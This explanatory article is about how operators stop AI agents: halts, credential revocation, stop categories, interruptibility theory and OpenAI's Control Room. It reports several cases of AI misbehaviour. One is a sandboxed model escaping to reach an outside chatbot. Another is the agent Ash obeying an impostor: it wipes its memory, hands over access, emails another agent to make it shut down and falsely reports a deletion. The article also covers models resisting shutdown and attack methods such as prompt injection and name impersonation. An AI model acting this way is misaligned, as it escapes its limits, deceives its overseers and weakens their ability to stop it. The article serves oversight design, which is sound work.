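# How to Stop an Autonomous AI Agent: Halting Execution, Revoking Credentials and Disabling Services

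## What it takes to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it take actions as well as produce text. Agents answer mail, write and run code, and buy things, and many work for long stretches without a person approving each step. The people responsible for an agent therefore need a way to stop it when something goes wrong, whether the cause is a careless instruction, a hostile message or a mistake by the model.

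A means of stopping an AI agent is popularly called a "kill switch". Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got out of its test environment and into another company's systems, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. An agent has many parts, often controlled by different companies, and people can interrupt it at several of them, although the name suggests a single switch. Three methods cover most of what people do in practice. An execution halt stops the computation that drives the agent. Credential revocation invalidates the keys, tokens or accounts the agent uses to act. Service disablement switches off a service that the agent depends on or through which a company offers it.

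### One order, from the email to the warehouse

Suppose a firm runs a purchasing agent that reads email and orders office supplies. An employee emails to say that the third floor is out of paper.

When the email reaches the firm's mail service, a trigger (a rule that starts the agent whenever new mail arrives) launches the harness. The harness is the conventional software that runs the model, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. It sends the model the agent's standing instructions, the text of the email and a list of tools, such as a catalogue search and an order form. The model may well run on an outside provider's computers. It returns text requesting the use of the order form, with a supplier, an item and a quantity.

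A model told to send an email only outputs a request, which becomes an action only when a program that holds the relevant account carries it out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how legal systems interrupt dangerous machinery, builds much of its argument on this gap between request and action. Text in which a model resists its own shutdown also has no effect unless a program acts on it. That program is ordinary software, and ordinary measures will stop it whatever the model produces.

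In the purchasing agent, that program is the harness. It attaches a credential that identifies the firm's account and sends the request over the network to the supplier's ordering service. The service checks the credential, records the order and returns a confirmation number. The harness passes the number to the model and the loop starts again. By then, someone at the supplier's warehouse has begun to pack the paper. The harness runs throughout as a process on a computer, either in the firm's building or at a cloud provider.

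An execution halt cuts this chain at the computer or at the harness. An administrator kills the process, cancels the job on the cloud platform, or blocks this one agent from receiving model output. The loop stops, and no new requests go out. The credential still works, though, so a second copy of the agent or an intruder who has copied the key can still place orders.

When an administrator revokes an agent's credential, the model and the harness keep running, but the supplier's system rejects their requests. How much this achieves depends on which credential the administrator revokes. If the agent loses its key to the order form but keeps its key to the mailbox, it can still email the supplier's sales desk and ask for paper. Revocation does work even when nobody knows which computer the agent is running on, because the outside service blocks the requests.

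Disabling a service can have very different effects depending on where in the same chain it happens. Switching off the mail trigger prevents new runs but lets the current one finish. Switching off the connector, the software that links the harness to the supplier, closes that route for every agent that uses it. Switching off the model stops every agent that depends on it, including well-behaved ones, unless their operators have set them up to fall back on another model. Withdrawing a model from its users counts as service disablement, whereas blocking one agent's access to it is an execution halt.

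None of the three cancels the order for paper once the supplier has recorded it. The order is then an in-flight action, one the agent had sent or queued before the stop took effect, and the firm has to cancel it by some other means.

### Interruptibility

Engineers and regulators call the wider property "interruptibility". The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries, has a companion report on agents that defines the term in its eighth principle. Under this definition, an agent is interruptible if human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and if the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

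For the purchasing agent, pausing means holding all orders while a buyer looks at the last few. Redirecting means telling the agent mid-task to use a different supplier while keeping the rest of its work. Stopping ends the task. Reversing means cancelling the orders already placed. All three methods can stop the agent, and some can pause it, but reversal needs a separate mechanism. Bengio and colleagues point to a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them as a unit. This works well for changes to the firm's own database, but less well for orders placed with a supplier, who may already have shipped the goods.

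The principle also assigns responsibilities. Developers should build stop mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning loop, as system-level privileges. Deployers, the organisations that put the agent to work, should decide how serious an anomaly must be before they intervene. Whoever controls the execution environment, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, is responsible for reverting the agent's effects when necessary. This last responsibility is the least settled, because a cloud company that hosts the purchasing agent can end its process immediately but has no authority to cancel its orders with the paper supplier.

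Bengio and colleagues also favour graduated responses over a simple choice between leaving an agent running and shutting it down. One of their examples, IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, has a "containment ladder" that begins with limits on how often an agent may call its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with an irreversible kill switch. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their principles address only agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. An agent that works exactly as its engineers built it but still pursues the wrong goals is outside the companion report's scope.

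### How many actions get through

The time between a fault and its end has four parts. Detection runs from the fault until a person or a monitor notices it. Decision runs from there until someone with the authority gives the order. Stop latency is the time from the order until the agent can take no further action. After that, in-flight actions still have to finish. A rough estimate of the damage follows:

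actions taken after the fault = action rate × total time

An agent that takes 20 actions a minute takes 200 in 10 minutes. The table shows one plausible way to divide those 10 minutes, using invented figures.

| Part of the total | Time | Actions at 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 min | 120 |
| Decision | 3 min | 60 |
| Stop latency | 30 s | 10 |
| In-flight actions finishing | 30 s | 10 |
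| Total | 10 min | 200 |

On these figures, a switch with no latency would reduce the count from 200 to 190. An alarm that caught the fault after one minute instead of six would halve it. Slowing the agent also helps. If the monitor automatically cuts the rate to 2 actions a minute as soon as it notices something odd, the remaining four minutes add 8 actions instead of 80, and the people deciding can take time to think. This is a good reason to include the lower rungs of a containment ladder. Running copies of the agent increases the count, and fifty agents with the same fault take 10,000 actions in the same ten minutes.

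The estimate is rough. A fault can change the rate of actions, as when an agent retries a failing request in a tight loop. The last line before the total assumes that the queue empties as fast as the agent filled it. The formula also doesn't weigh actions by the harm they do. Perhaps 190 of the 200 are catalogue searches, and one order for ten thousand boxes would matter more than all the other actions combined.

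Deciding to stop a machine can take longer than every other step, even when the machine is far simpler than an AI agent. Perez recounts how, in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence that the campaign worked, but in both, the escalator could stop at once and nearly all of the delay was the time people took to act.

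People often have too little time to intervene when an agent goes wrong. Perez cites an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of an agent's violations before they happened, on average 3.7 steps ahead. If each step is one action and the agent takes 20 actions a minute, that is about 11 seconds of warning, too little for a manager to read an alert, open a console and decide what to do. Such a short warning helps only if the monitor can pause the agent automatically, and then the firm has to accept pauses for false alarms.

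### Seven questions

Many stops exist only in a policy document or as a button on a screen. A stop is actionable if an identified party can order it, it reaches its target within a known time, and somebody has tested it. Otherwise it is nominal. Perez offers some evidence that stops are rare. He had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly technical capacity in cases involving agents, and mostly legal authority in cases of informational, economic or societal harm. The percentages deserve some caution because language models did the coding. Laws that require a stop mostly do not specify the details that determine whether it would work.

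Seven questions bring those details out.

1. Who may order it? The answer should be a person or role that staff can reach at the hour when the fault occurs. By Perez's account the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system and none can stop all of it. IT Brew raises the same doubt about agents inside business software, where the button could belong to the vendor or to the customer's chief information officer. Oil refineries have had to deal with a related gap between the person who sees the danger and the person entitled to act. After a fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A firm could do likewise for the stock clerk who notices forty identical orders.

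2. Can that person identify the target? If the purchasing agent logs in with a buyer's own account, the supplier's records do not separate its orders from hers, and revoking the account locks her out too. Two security executives whom IT Brew interviewed recommend the obvious remedy: keep an inventory of agents and give each one an identity separate from the human who launched it.

3. Does the stop act where the agent cannot alter it? A line in the agent's instructions does not qualify, nor does a setting in a file that the agent can edit. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in guidance that Bengio and colleagues describe, recommends running kill switches on a separate control plane, meaning a layer of the infrastructure that manages the agent and that the agent cannot reach. Separation alone does not make the layer safe from everyone else. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical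 plant found malware whose makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely.

4. What is its worst-case latency? An average hides the bad day, and a console can display "stopped" well before the last request has gone out. A token may stay valid for the rest of its lifetime after an administrator has closed the account behind it. Even a latency of 35 seconds, the limit that comes up later with OpenAI's Control Room, leaves an agent at 20 actions a minute time for about 12 more.

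5. Does it reach copies, sub-agents and queued work, and does it prevent a restart? Cloud platforms routinely restart a process that has died, which is helpful after a crash and unhelpful after a deliberate halt. Machine builders have a firm rule here. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, the stop must hold until a human resets it by hand, no start command may work in the meantime, and the reset itself must not set the machine going. An agent's stop needs the same latch. It also needs a list of what the agent has spawned, because a halt at one point leaves scheduled tasks and sub-agents alone. Bengio and colleagues name terminating both among the steps for retiring an agent safely, and they leave the study of how to do it to future work.

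6. What state does it leave? The goal is a safe state, in which the stopped system causes no further harm and people can inspect or restart it. If the harness dies after the supplier has recorded an order but before the firm's own ledger has, a restarted agent may order the paper again. Deleting the agent's files in a hurry can also destroy the record of what it did.

7. Has anyone exercised it? A drill finds the administrator who lacks the permission, the agent missing from the inventory and the key that two systems share. US law requires operators of hazardous process plants to maintain their emergency shutdown systems, although most of them will seldom need one. A firm that has never halted its purchasing agent on a quiet afternoon has only a guess for question 4.

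If the answer to any of these questions is no, the stop exists in name only, at least for the fault in question. The answers also change over time, so a stop that covered everything in March may miss sub-agents that a developer added in June.

### Abrupt and orderly stops

The sixth question has a long history in machine engineering. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the sixth edition of its standard IEC 60204-1 for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Manufacturers use these categories to describe their products, as Universal Robots does in *Stop Categories*.

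| Category | In a machine | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | Kill the process and revoke every credential immediately, whatever the agent is doing |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | Accept no new work, finish or cancel the current order, save the log, then kill and revoke |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | Pause the agent with its process and credentials intact |

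The right-hand column is an analogy and not part of the standard, but it shows the trade-offs of each choice. A category 0 stop takes effect fastest and is the most likely to leave an order half-finished. In a chemical plant, such a stop can be dangerous, since the running process controls heat and pressure and an abrupt halt may release them. Perez models what he calls a sequenced shutdown on these plants. He sees the same problem in agents, where a clean stop has to close the scheduled tasks and sent instructions one by one.

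A category 1 stop avoids most of the mess but takes longer, and with an agent, something has to carry out the orderly shutdown. If the operator no longer trusts the model, the harness or a separate program must finish the order and save the log, and that code has to exist before the emergency. A category 2 stop is the easiest to undo, which suits a buyer who wants to check a suspicious invoice, but it leaves in place everything the agent needs to act. For emergency stops, ISO allows categories 0 and 1 and leaves the choice to a risk assessment.

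A machine's power is also simpler than an agent's. A motor stops when its current is cut. An agent depends on computation, model output and credentials, which may come from three different companies, and removing one of them is not always a category 0 stop, as the purchasing agent with a working mailbox shows. Process plants offer a useful default for failures. In a common design, a loss of power or signal itself drives the process toward its safe state. Software with the same property is called fail-closed. If the system that checks the agent's actions breaks down, the actions stop too.

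ISO also requires designers to arrange the emergency stop so that the person at the button does not have to consider the consequences of pressing it. This requirement will be hard to meet with AI agents, because an administrator who is about to kill a purchasing agent has to consider that it may be halfway through a payment. The firm can remove much of that burden by deciding beforehand what should happen. It might make category 1 the standing rule, allow the agent thirty seconds to finish the current order, and then have the control plane kill the process and revoke the keys.

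## Asking the agent itself to stop: the Agents of Chaos study

The simplest way to stop an agent is to type "stop" into the chat where it takes its instructions, which requires no control plane. Many people will try this first, and with a well-behaved agent it may be enough. But the model has to judge correctly whether the sender is entitled to give the order, and the agent has to be capable of carrying it out. Neither condition held in an experiment in early 2026.

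### Six agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and had twenty AI researchers interact with them over two weeks. Many of the researchers tried to break the agents. The live period ran from 2 to 17 February, according to the study's website (Shapira, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to messaging services, tools, memory files and a scheduler. Four used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own cloud virtual machine, an email account and access to the group-chat service Discord. Each could run any command on its machine and edit any file in its workspace, including the files that held its own instructions.

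Every agent had an owner, who had configured it and could change its permissions. Anyone else who wrote to it was a non-owner. The model got this distinction only from its standing instructions, which named the owner.

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in detail, nearly all of them failures, and five more in which an attack did not work. They looked for examples and did not estimate rates, so the cases show that a failure can happen but not how often. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded.

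### A copied name

The successful impersonation, on 10 February, was of Chris, the owner of an agent named Ash. A non-owner had been pressing Ash for information about other users, and Ash had refused and referred the questions to Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash refused again. Discord also gives each account a permanent user ID, which had not changed.

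The impostor then opened a new private channel with Ash under the same copied name. The model's input there didn't include the earlier conversation, so Ash had no sign that this "Chris" was suspect and accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity. On the impostor's instructions, Ash began preparing to shut down its system. It also wiped the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of past conversations, took a new name, and handed over administrative access.

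The shutdown may never have finished. The case summary lists it as completed, but the screenshot caption describes an agent that had only begun to prepare for it. The damage to the files is better documented, and the web edition of *Agents of Chaos* lists separate logs of the overwriting and the recovery.

Accepting stop orders without authentication creates another way to attack an agent. An impostor with the same access to a purchasing agent could halt a firm's orders in its busiest week or erase the record of what the agent had bought. Escalators, by contrast, can have a stop button that anyone may press because the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe, although Perez notes that a needless stop can still injure riders.

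### What the harness can check

A language model receives the owner's order, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page in the same form, as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). Shapira and colleagues argue that this means the model cannot reliably authenticate instructions. An impostor can also write that a message comes from the owner. For the same reason, they regard prompt injection (planting instructions in material the model will read) as a structural feature of these systems that developers cannot simply patch.

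Models can still be good at spotting suspicious text. Ash rejected more than fourteen variations of an attack that used fake system commands and made-up authority tags. But its answers depended on context and wording. One researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit, then added instructions to the document, including one to get other agents to shut down. According to the web edition of *Agents of Chaos*, Ash refused about half the time, and the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash then sent another agent, Flux, manipulative emails meant to make it shut down. A stop order can therefore come from another agent, which may be acting for an attacker.

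Discord sends the harness each message with the sender's permanent ID in a separate field, and this ID stays the same when the sender changes their display name. Ordinary code can compare it with a stored ID before the model sees the message, and the result will be the same in every channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the model's instructions. That would have helped here, but they call it a partial remedy, and it works only where a platform supplies a stable ID.

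A digital signature is stronger and does not depend on the platform. The owner's device holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the exact contents of the order. The harness then checks the signature with a matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, and changing one word of the order invalidates it. The order should also carry a time and a serial number, so that an attacker who has recorded a genuine order cannot reuse it. The check is a calculation, so guilt, urgency and flattery cannot affect it. Once it succeeds, the harness can end the process without consulting the model.

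However, a signature proves only that the sender has the key, which may be stolen. An owner may also lose the usual means of proof, and another case in the study shows how agents might respond. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents disbelieved the email, then sought confirmation through the same Discord account, where an impostor could have confirmed their suspicions. They also rejected offers to provide photographic proof and answer personal questions. They were right to refuse this time, but they would also have refused an owner whose account really had been stolen. A firm should give a second person a separate way to stop the agent.

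Authentication can be stricter for some orders than for others. Most of the harm to Ash came from deleting files and reassigning access, and an emergency stop requires neither. The firm with the purchasing agent could let any employee pause the agent but require a signed order to resume it, erase its memory or change its administrator. Someone could still pause it as a prank and delay the third floor's paper, but the delay would do little harm, and the harness can record who caused it.

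### Agreeing to stop

Even when an order to stop is genuine, an agent may only promise to obey it. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them used this to extract larger and larger concessions, ending with a demand that it leave the Discord server. Ash agreed, but only a server administrator could remove it, and it couldn't halt its own processing. It announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times and replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. After more than an hour, Chris told Ash that the server belonged to it, and Ash agreed to stay. Chris was its real owner, but Ash had also taken orders from someone posing as its owner. An agent that resumes at the next convincing message lacks the latch that machine builders insist on for stop controls.

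An agent may also be unable to stop work it has already started. A researcher acting as a non-owner asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch the file for changes. Ash launched two background scripts with no condition for ending and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly answered that the processes would be hard to kill later, among other problems, but it left both scripts running. Such scripts don't read chat messages, so somebody has to find them on the machine and end them.

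In a related test, a non-owner told Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other. Shapira and colleagues report that the exchange lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and ran for over a week before the owner intervened. On the website, Shapira says it lasted about an hour, after which both agents cancelled their own scheduled jobs. The accounts conflict on whether the agents stopped themselves, so the episode is poor evidence for either conclusion.

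An agent's own report that it has stopped is weak evidence too. After resetting its mail program, Ash said a secret email had been deleted, but Chris could still see the message in the mailbox. An operator who reads "I have stopped" should check the list of running processes.

### Learning under interruption

Even when the order is genuine and the agent can comply, it might learn to avoid being stopped if stops reduce its reward during training. Orseau and Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

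Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for carrying drops to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator wanted to protect the robot from the rain but still have the boxes carried in.

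Orseau and Armstrong's remedy begins by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, and not as part of the task. Their interruption scheme has three components. A function I gives, for each situation, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it calls for an interruption. An interruption policy specifies what the agent does while interrupted, such as standing still. A number θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often an interruption takes effect. At each step:

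chance of an action = θ × I × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)

The designers decide what triggers an interruption, and Orseau and Armstrong mention a digitally signed message as one possibility. The learned policy does not determine whether the interruption happens. What the agent learns from being interrupted depends on the learning rule.

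Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules. Both keep an estimate of how much future reward each action will bring, and after every step both move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward now + discount × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward now + discount × value of the next action actually taken

The discount makes later reward count for less. In this example, the discount is 0.9 and the current reward is 0. The next action is worth 1 if the operator allows it and 0 if the operator interrupts. The operator interrupts half the time.

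| What happens next | Q-learning target | Sarsa target |
|---|---|---|
| The action goes ahead | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| The operator interrupts | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not the agent got to take it, so interruptions don't change its target. Sarsa uses what actually happened, so the interruptions halve its estimate. If another course of action is worth 0.6, the Sarsa agent switches to it, much as the robot stayed indoors, while the Q-learning agent does not. In the example behind Orseau and Armstrong's proof, an agent accepts a reward of 0.9 per step where no one can interrupt it instead of 1 per step elsewhere.

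A small change fixes Sarsa. During an interruption, the modified rule, called "Safe Sarsa", computes the target from an action the agent's own policy would have picked instead of the one forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa both eventually behave as if they will never be interrupted again.

The guarantee requires a button that sometimes fails. An agent that is always interrupted in some situation may never learn what would happen if it continued, so θ has to start below 1 and rise towards it. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets θ to 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, where c is a constant no larger than 1. If c is 1, in a situation that fully calls for an interruption, about one press in seven would fail after a thousand steps and one in fourteen after a million. A smaller c makes failures rarer but does not eliminate them. Orseau and Armstrong leave open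 whether θ could rise faster.

### What the theory leaves out for language-model agents

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent faces a finite set of situations, can reach each one from any other and visits each without limit, and that its reward function already describes the task correctly. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run. Neither setting describes a purchasing agent built on a language model. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while the agent works, so killing the process does not change them, although a note in a memory file might affect what the agent does later. When developers do train language models by reinforcement learning, they commonly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly. These methods are a form of policy search, and Orseau and Armstrong could not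 say whether policy-search algorithms are easy to make safely interruptible.

A language model can also come to resist shutdown without ever having been interrupted. Its training data includes a lot of text about people switching off machines, and it can infer from an email that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished. Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, but researchers contrived the scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The theory also concerns interruptions that someone imposes, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey a request to stop.

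Asking the agent to stop can still be the best first step when the model is behaving normally, because the agent may know which order is half-finished. Orseau and Armstrong say that stops with advance notice, where the agent should prepare for the interruption as well as accept it, may need a completely different solution. Until one exists, a firm can use the request to begin a category 1 stop, then kill the agent on schedule regardless of its reply.

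## Halting execution: OpenAI's Control Room

Stopping an agent on schedule requires a halt that doesn't depend on the agent. In September 2026, OpenAI expected an automatic halt to end one of its training runs, but the halt failed. The run involved an internal research model working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model's actions can affect. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the model found a gap in the sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later.

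OpenAI said afterwards that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The statement, as NDTV quotes it, does not identify who was confused. It may have been the reviewer, the researchers who owned the run, or both.

Staff who believe that dangerous runs end automatically have some reason to assume that a run still going is harmless. An automatic stop that fails silently can therefore be worse than none, because reviewers without one know that somebody must act. An alert can prevent this mistake by showing whether a stop order has gone out and whether the run has ended.

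OpenAI then paused some training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The pause was the company's second in three months. The first came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

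On 9 November, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, OpenAI announced a new way to halt research jobs. OpenAI's post *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs using the company's models across its research infrastructure and can cut off their model output within 35 seconds.

### How Control Room stops a job

The system has three parts. The workload is the research job, such as a reinforcement learning experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task. Its code plays the same role as the harness in the purchasing agent. The inference engine is the model running on its processors ("inference" means using a model to produce output). The Control Room service keeps the list of jobs and decides which may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence:

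1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, names the approved safety case that covers it and requests an ID.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the ID.
3. The job sends a request for model output to an inference engine, with the ID attached.
4. Before generating anything, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may still run. If it may, the engine generates a response and sends it back. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for as long as the job needs output.
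5. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks that ID as stopped.
6. The job requests more output. This time the check fails and the engine refuses.

According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI requires a safety case for every research workload in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Registration also produces an inventory in which every job that gets output has an ID linked to an approval, so someone ordering a stop can identify the target.

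A job may use several models, and a stop order applies to every model working under the same ID, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Other jobs that use those models continue, so the order halts execution without withdrawing the models.

In response to the July intrusion, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. A halt this broad makes sense when nobody knows how far a fault extends, but it stops far more research than necessary when only one job is misbehaving.

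The order in step 5 can come from a model instead of a person. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a second model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model in training and either raises an alert or pauses the job directly, depending on the risk.

### Why the engine does the checking

OpenAI put the stop in the inference layer, which has fewer code paths than the workloads, and those paths are uniform and centrally run. It decided against putting the stop in each workload's code, for instance as a rule that the job must quit when it receives a certain signal. Raj reports that this was because many different researchers write the workloads and change them often.

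Suppose, for illustration, that there are 300 workloads, and each has a 1% chance that its stop code is missing or broken. On average, three of them would fail to stop when ordered. If the faults are independent, the chance that all 300 would stop is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the check is instead in four shared code paths, each with the same 1% chance of failure, the chance that all four work is about 96%. Four paths are also few enough to test every day.

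Another reason to keep the stop program outside the workload is that the agent itself might kill it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work alone for very long periods, that found many of its processes stuck. It issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The model seems to have been trying to clear the stuck processes, but the command would also have killed a stop program running there under the same permissions. OpenAI classed the incident as low-severity, which may be right for that machine, where nothing happened, but it would be serious on a machine whose safety depended on one of those processes.

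A workload cannot skip Control Room's check, because the engine runs it on a different system. Any engine that runs without the check is still a weak point. According to The Insider, OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system.

### Where the 35 seconds come from

A busy research job may request model output many times a second. If every request had to be checked with Control Room, the service would have to handle as much traffic as all the engines combined. OpenAI therefore stores recent answers in a cache, which it says causes the delay. In the simplest design, an engine that receives permission for a job treats it as permitted for a fixed time before checking again. A stop order that arrives just after a check has no effect until that time runs out.

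In a hypothetical case, a job makes 100 requests a second to one engine, and the whole delay comes from the lifetime of the cached permission.

| Life of a cached permission | Checks with Control Room per hour | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | 360,000 | Almost none |
| 1 second | 3,600 | 1 second |
| 5 seconds | 720 | 5 seconds |
| 35 seconds | About 103 | 35 seconds |

If stop orders arrive at random moments, the average delay in the last row is about 17.5 seconds, half the maximum that OpenAI publishes.

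The company is working to eliminate the delay. Checking every request afresh would do this, but with the drawback shown in the first row. Control Room could also notify the engines as soon as a job's status changes, which needs much less traffic. Because networks sometimes lose messages, a careful designer would keep the expiry time as a backstop. Most stops would then be almost instant, but the worst-case delay would not change.

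It is not entirely clear when the 35 seconds start. In the introduction to OpenAI's post, they start with "a decision to intervene". In a more precise sentence quoted by The Indian Express, they start when Control Room receives the instruction. The two moments are nearly the same for an automated monitor, but a person who decides to stop a job may need minutes to log in and find the right ID before the 35 seconds begin.

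The check happens before the engine starts generating, so it cannot stop a response already under way. For 35 seconds to be the maximum, the engine must either cut a long response short or finish it within that time. The press accounts explain how the next request is refused but do not cover responses already under way.

### The price of failing closed

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines refuse all requests from the jobs under this rule until the service recovers, 凤凰网 reports. At the time of the announcement, the rule applied to all research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the remaining research within days, according to The Insider.

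The drawback is lost research time. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, during which every frontier job that needs model output has to wait. If the engines also work 99.9% of the time and the failures don't overlap, the wait doubles to about 86 minutes. These percentages are only illustrations. The actual loss would also depend on how the workloads handle a refusal, since one that crashes instead of retrying may lose hours of work rather than minutes. The cache might hide an outage of a few seconds, because engines could keep using permissions they already hold.

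If Control Room failed open instead, an outage would not interrupt research, but anyone who could crash the system could remove its control over every job at once. An agent could also do this, even by accident. Because Control Room fails closed, a crash stops model output. OpenAI can also shut it down deliberately to stop model output for all the frontier research it covers.

Tampering is harder to deal with than a crash. If an intruder makes Control Room approve every request, it stays in service and the engines keep working as usual, so the rule helps only if something detects the change. Long outages also give researchers a reason to look for ways around the system, and the stop would not affect an engine running outside it.

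### What a stopped job can still do

A stopped job loses only its model output. The workload's code keeps running, as ETV Bharat and CIOL point out. The purchasing agent's harness might receive a request to place an order one second before the halt and carry it out one second after. Background programs the agent has started would also continue, like the two scripts Ash left running in the Agents of Chaos study. The agent's credentials remain valid, and actions that have already reached outside systems still proceed.

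Control Room governs OpenAI's own engines, but a job might get model output from somewhere else. The model in the September run had reached an outside chatbot. Halting a job at the engine is therefore much more dependable when the job cannot reach the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to test the barriers.

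A restart could also undo the halt, because the stop applies to an ID and workload code gets an ID by requesting one. If a stopped workload could register again, the halt would lack the latch that machine builders require. Control Room could prevent this by suspending the safety case along with the job, so that a new registration would need a new approval. The published step-by-step accounts do not cover re-registration.

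Control Room does not cover the models that OpenAI's customers use. Raj reports that OpenAI says its customer-facing systems are more centralised and that it already has ways to take a model offline there. For a firm whose purchasing agent runs on an OpenAI model, Control Room is useful mainly as a design to copy.

Outsiders also have little evidence of how well it works. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, no count of the jobs it has stopped this way and no figures for false alarms that led to a stop. The 35-second limit is the company's own claim, and independent tests would show whether it holds under heavy load or during a partial network failure. The number of stops would show how much practice the staff have had.

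The rate of false alarms may matter most, because it affects how people respond to true ones. Suppose 10 jobs in 10,000 are misbehaving, and a monitor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise about 10 true alerts and 100 false ones. A reviewer who learns that about eleven in twelve alerts are false will tend to assume the next one is too.

### Thirty minutes to decide

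A month before the September run, OpenAI adopted a rule that seems to address this tendency. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which applies the fail-closed principle to human decisions.

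The rule and Control Room together give a worst case for such an alert. The teams take the full 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, and the stop takes 35 seconds more:

1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 35) ≈ 0.98

The decision accounts for about 98% of the delay. For an agent taking 20 actions a minute, shortening the decision from 30 minutes to 10 would prevent 400 actions, while eliminating the other 35 seconds of delay would prevent about 12.

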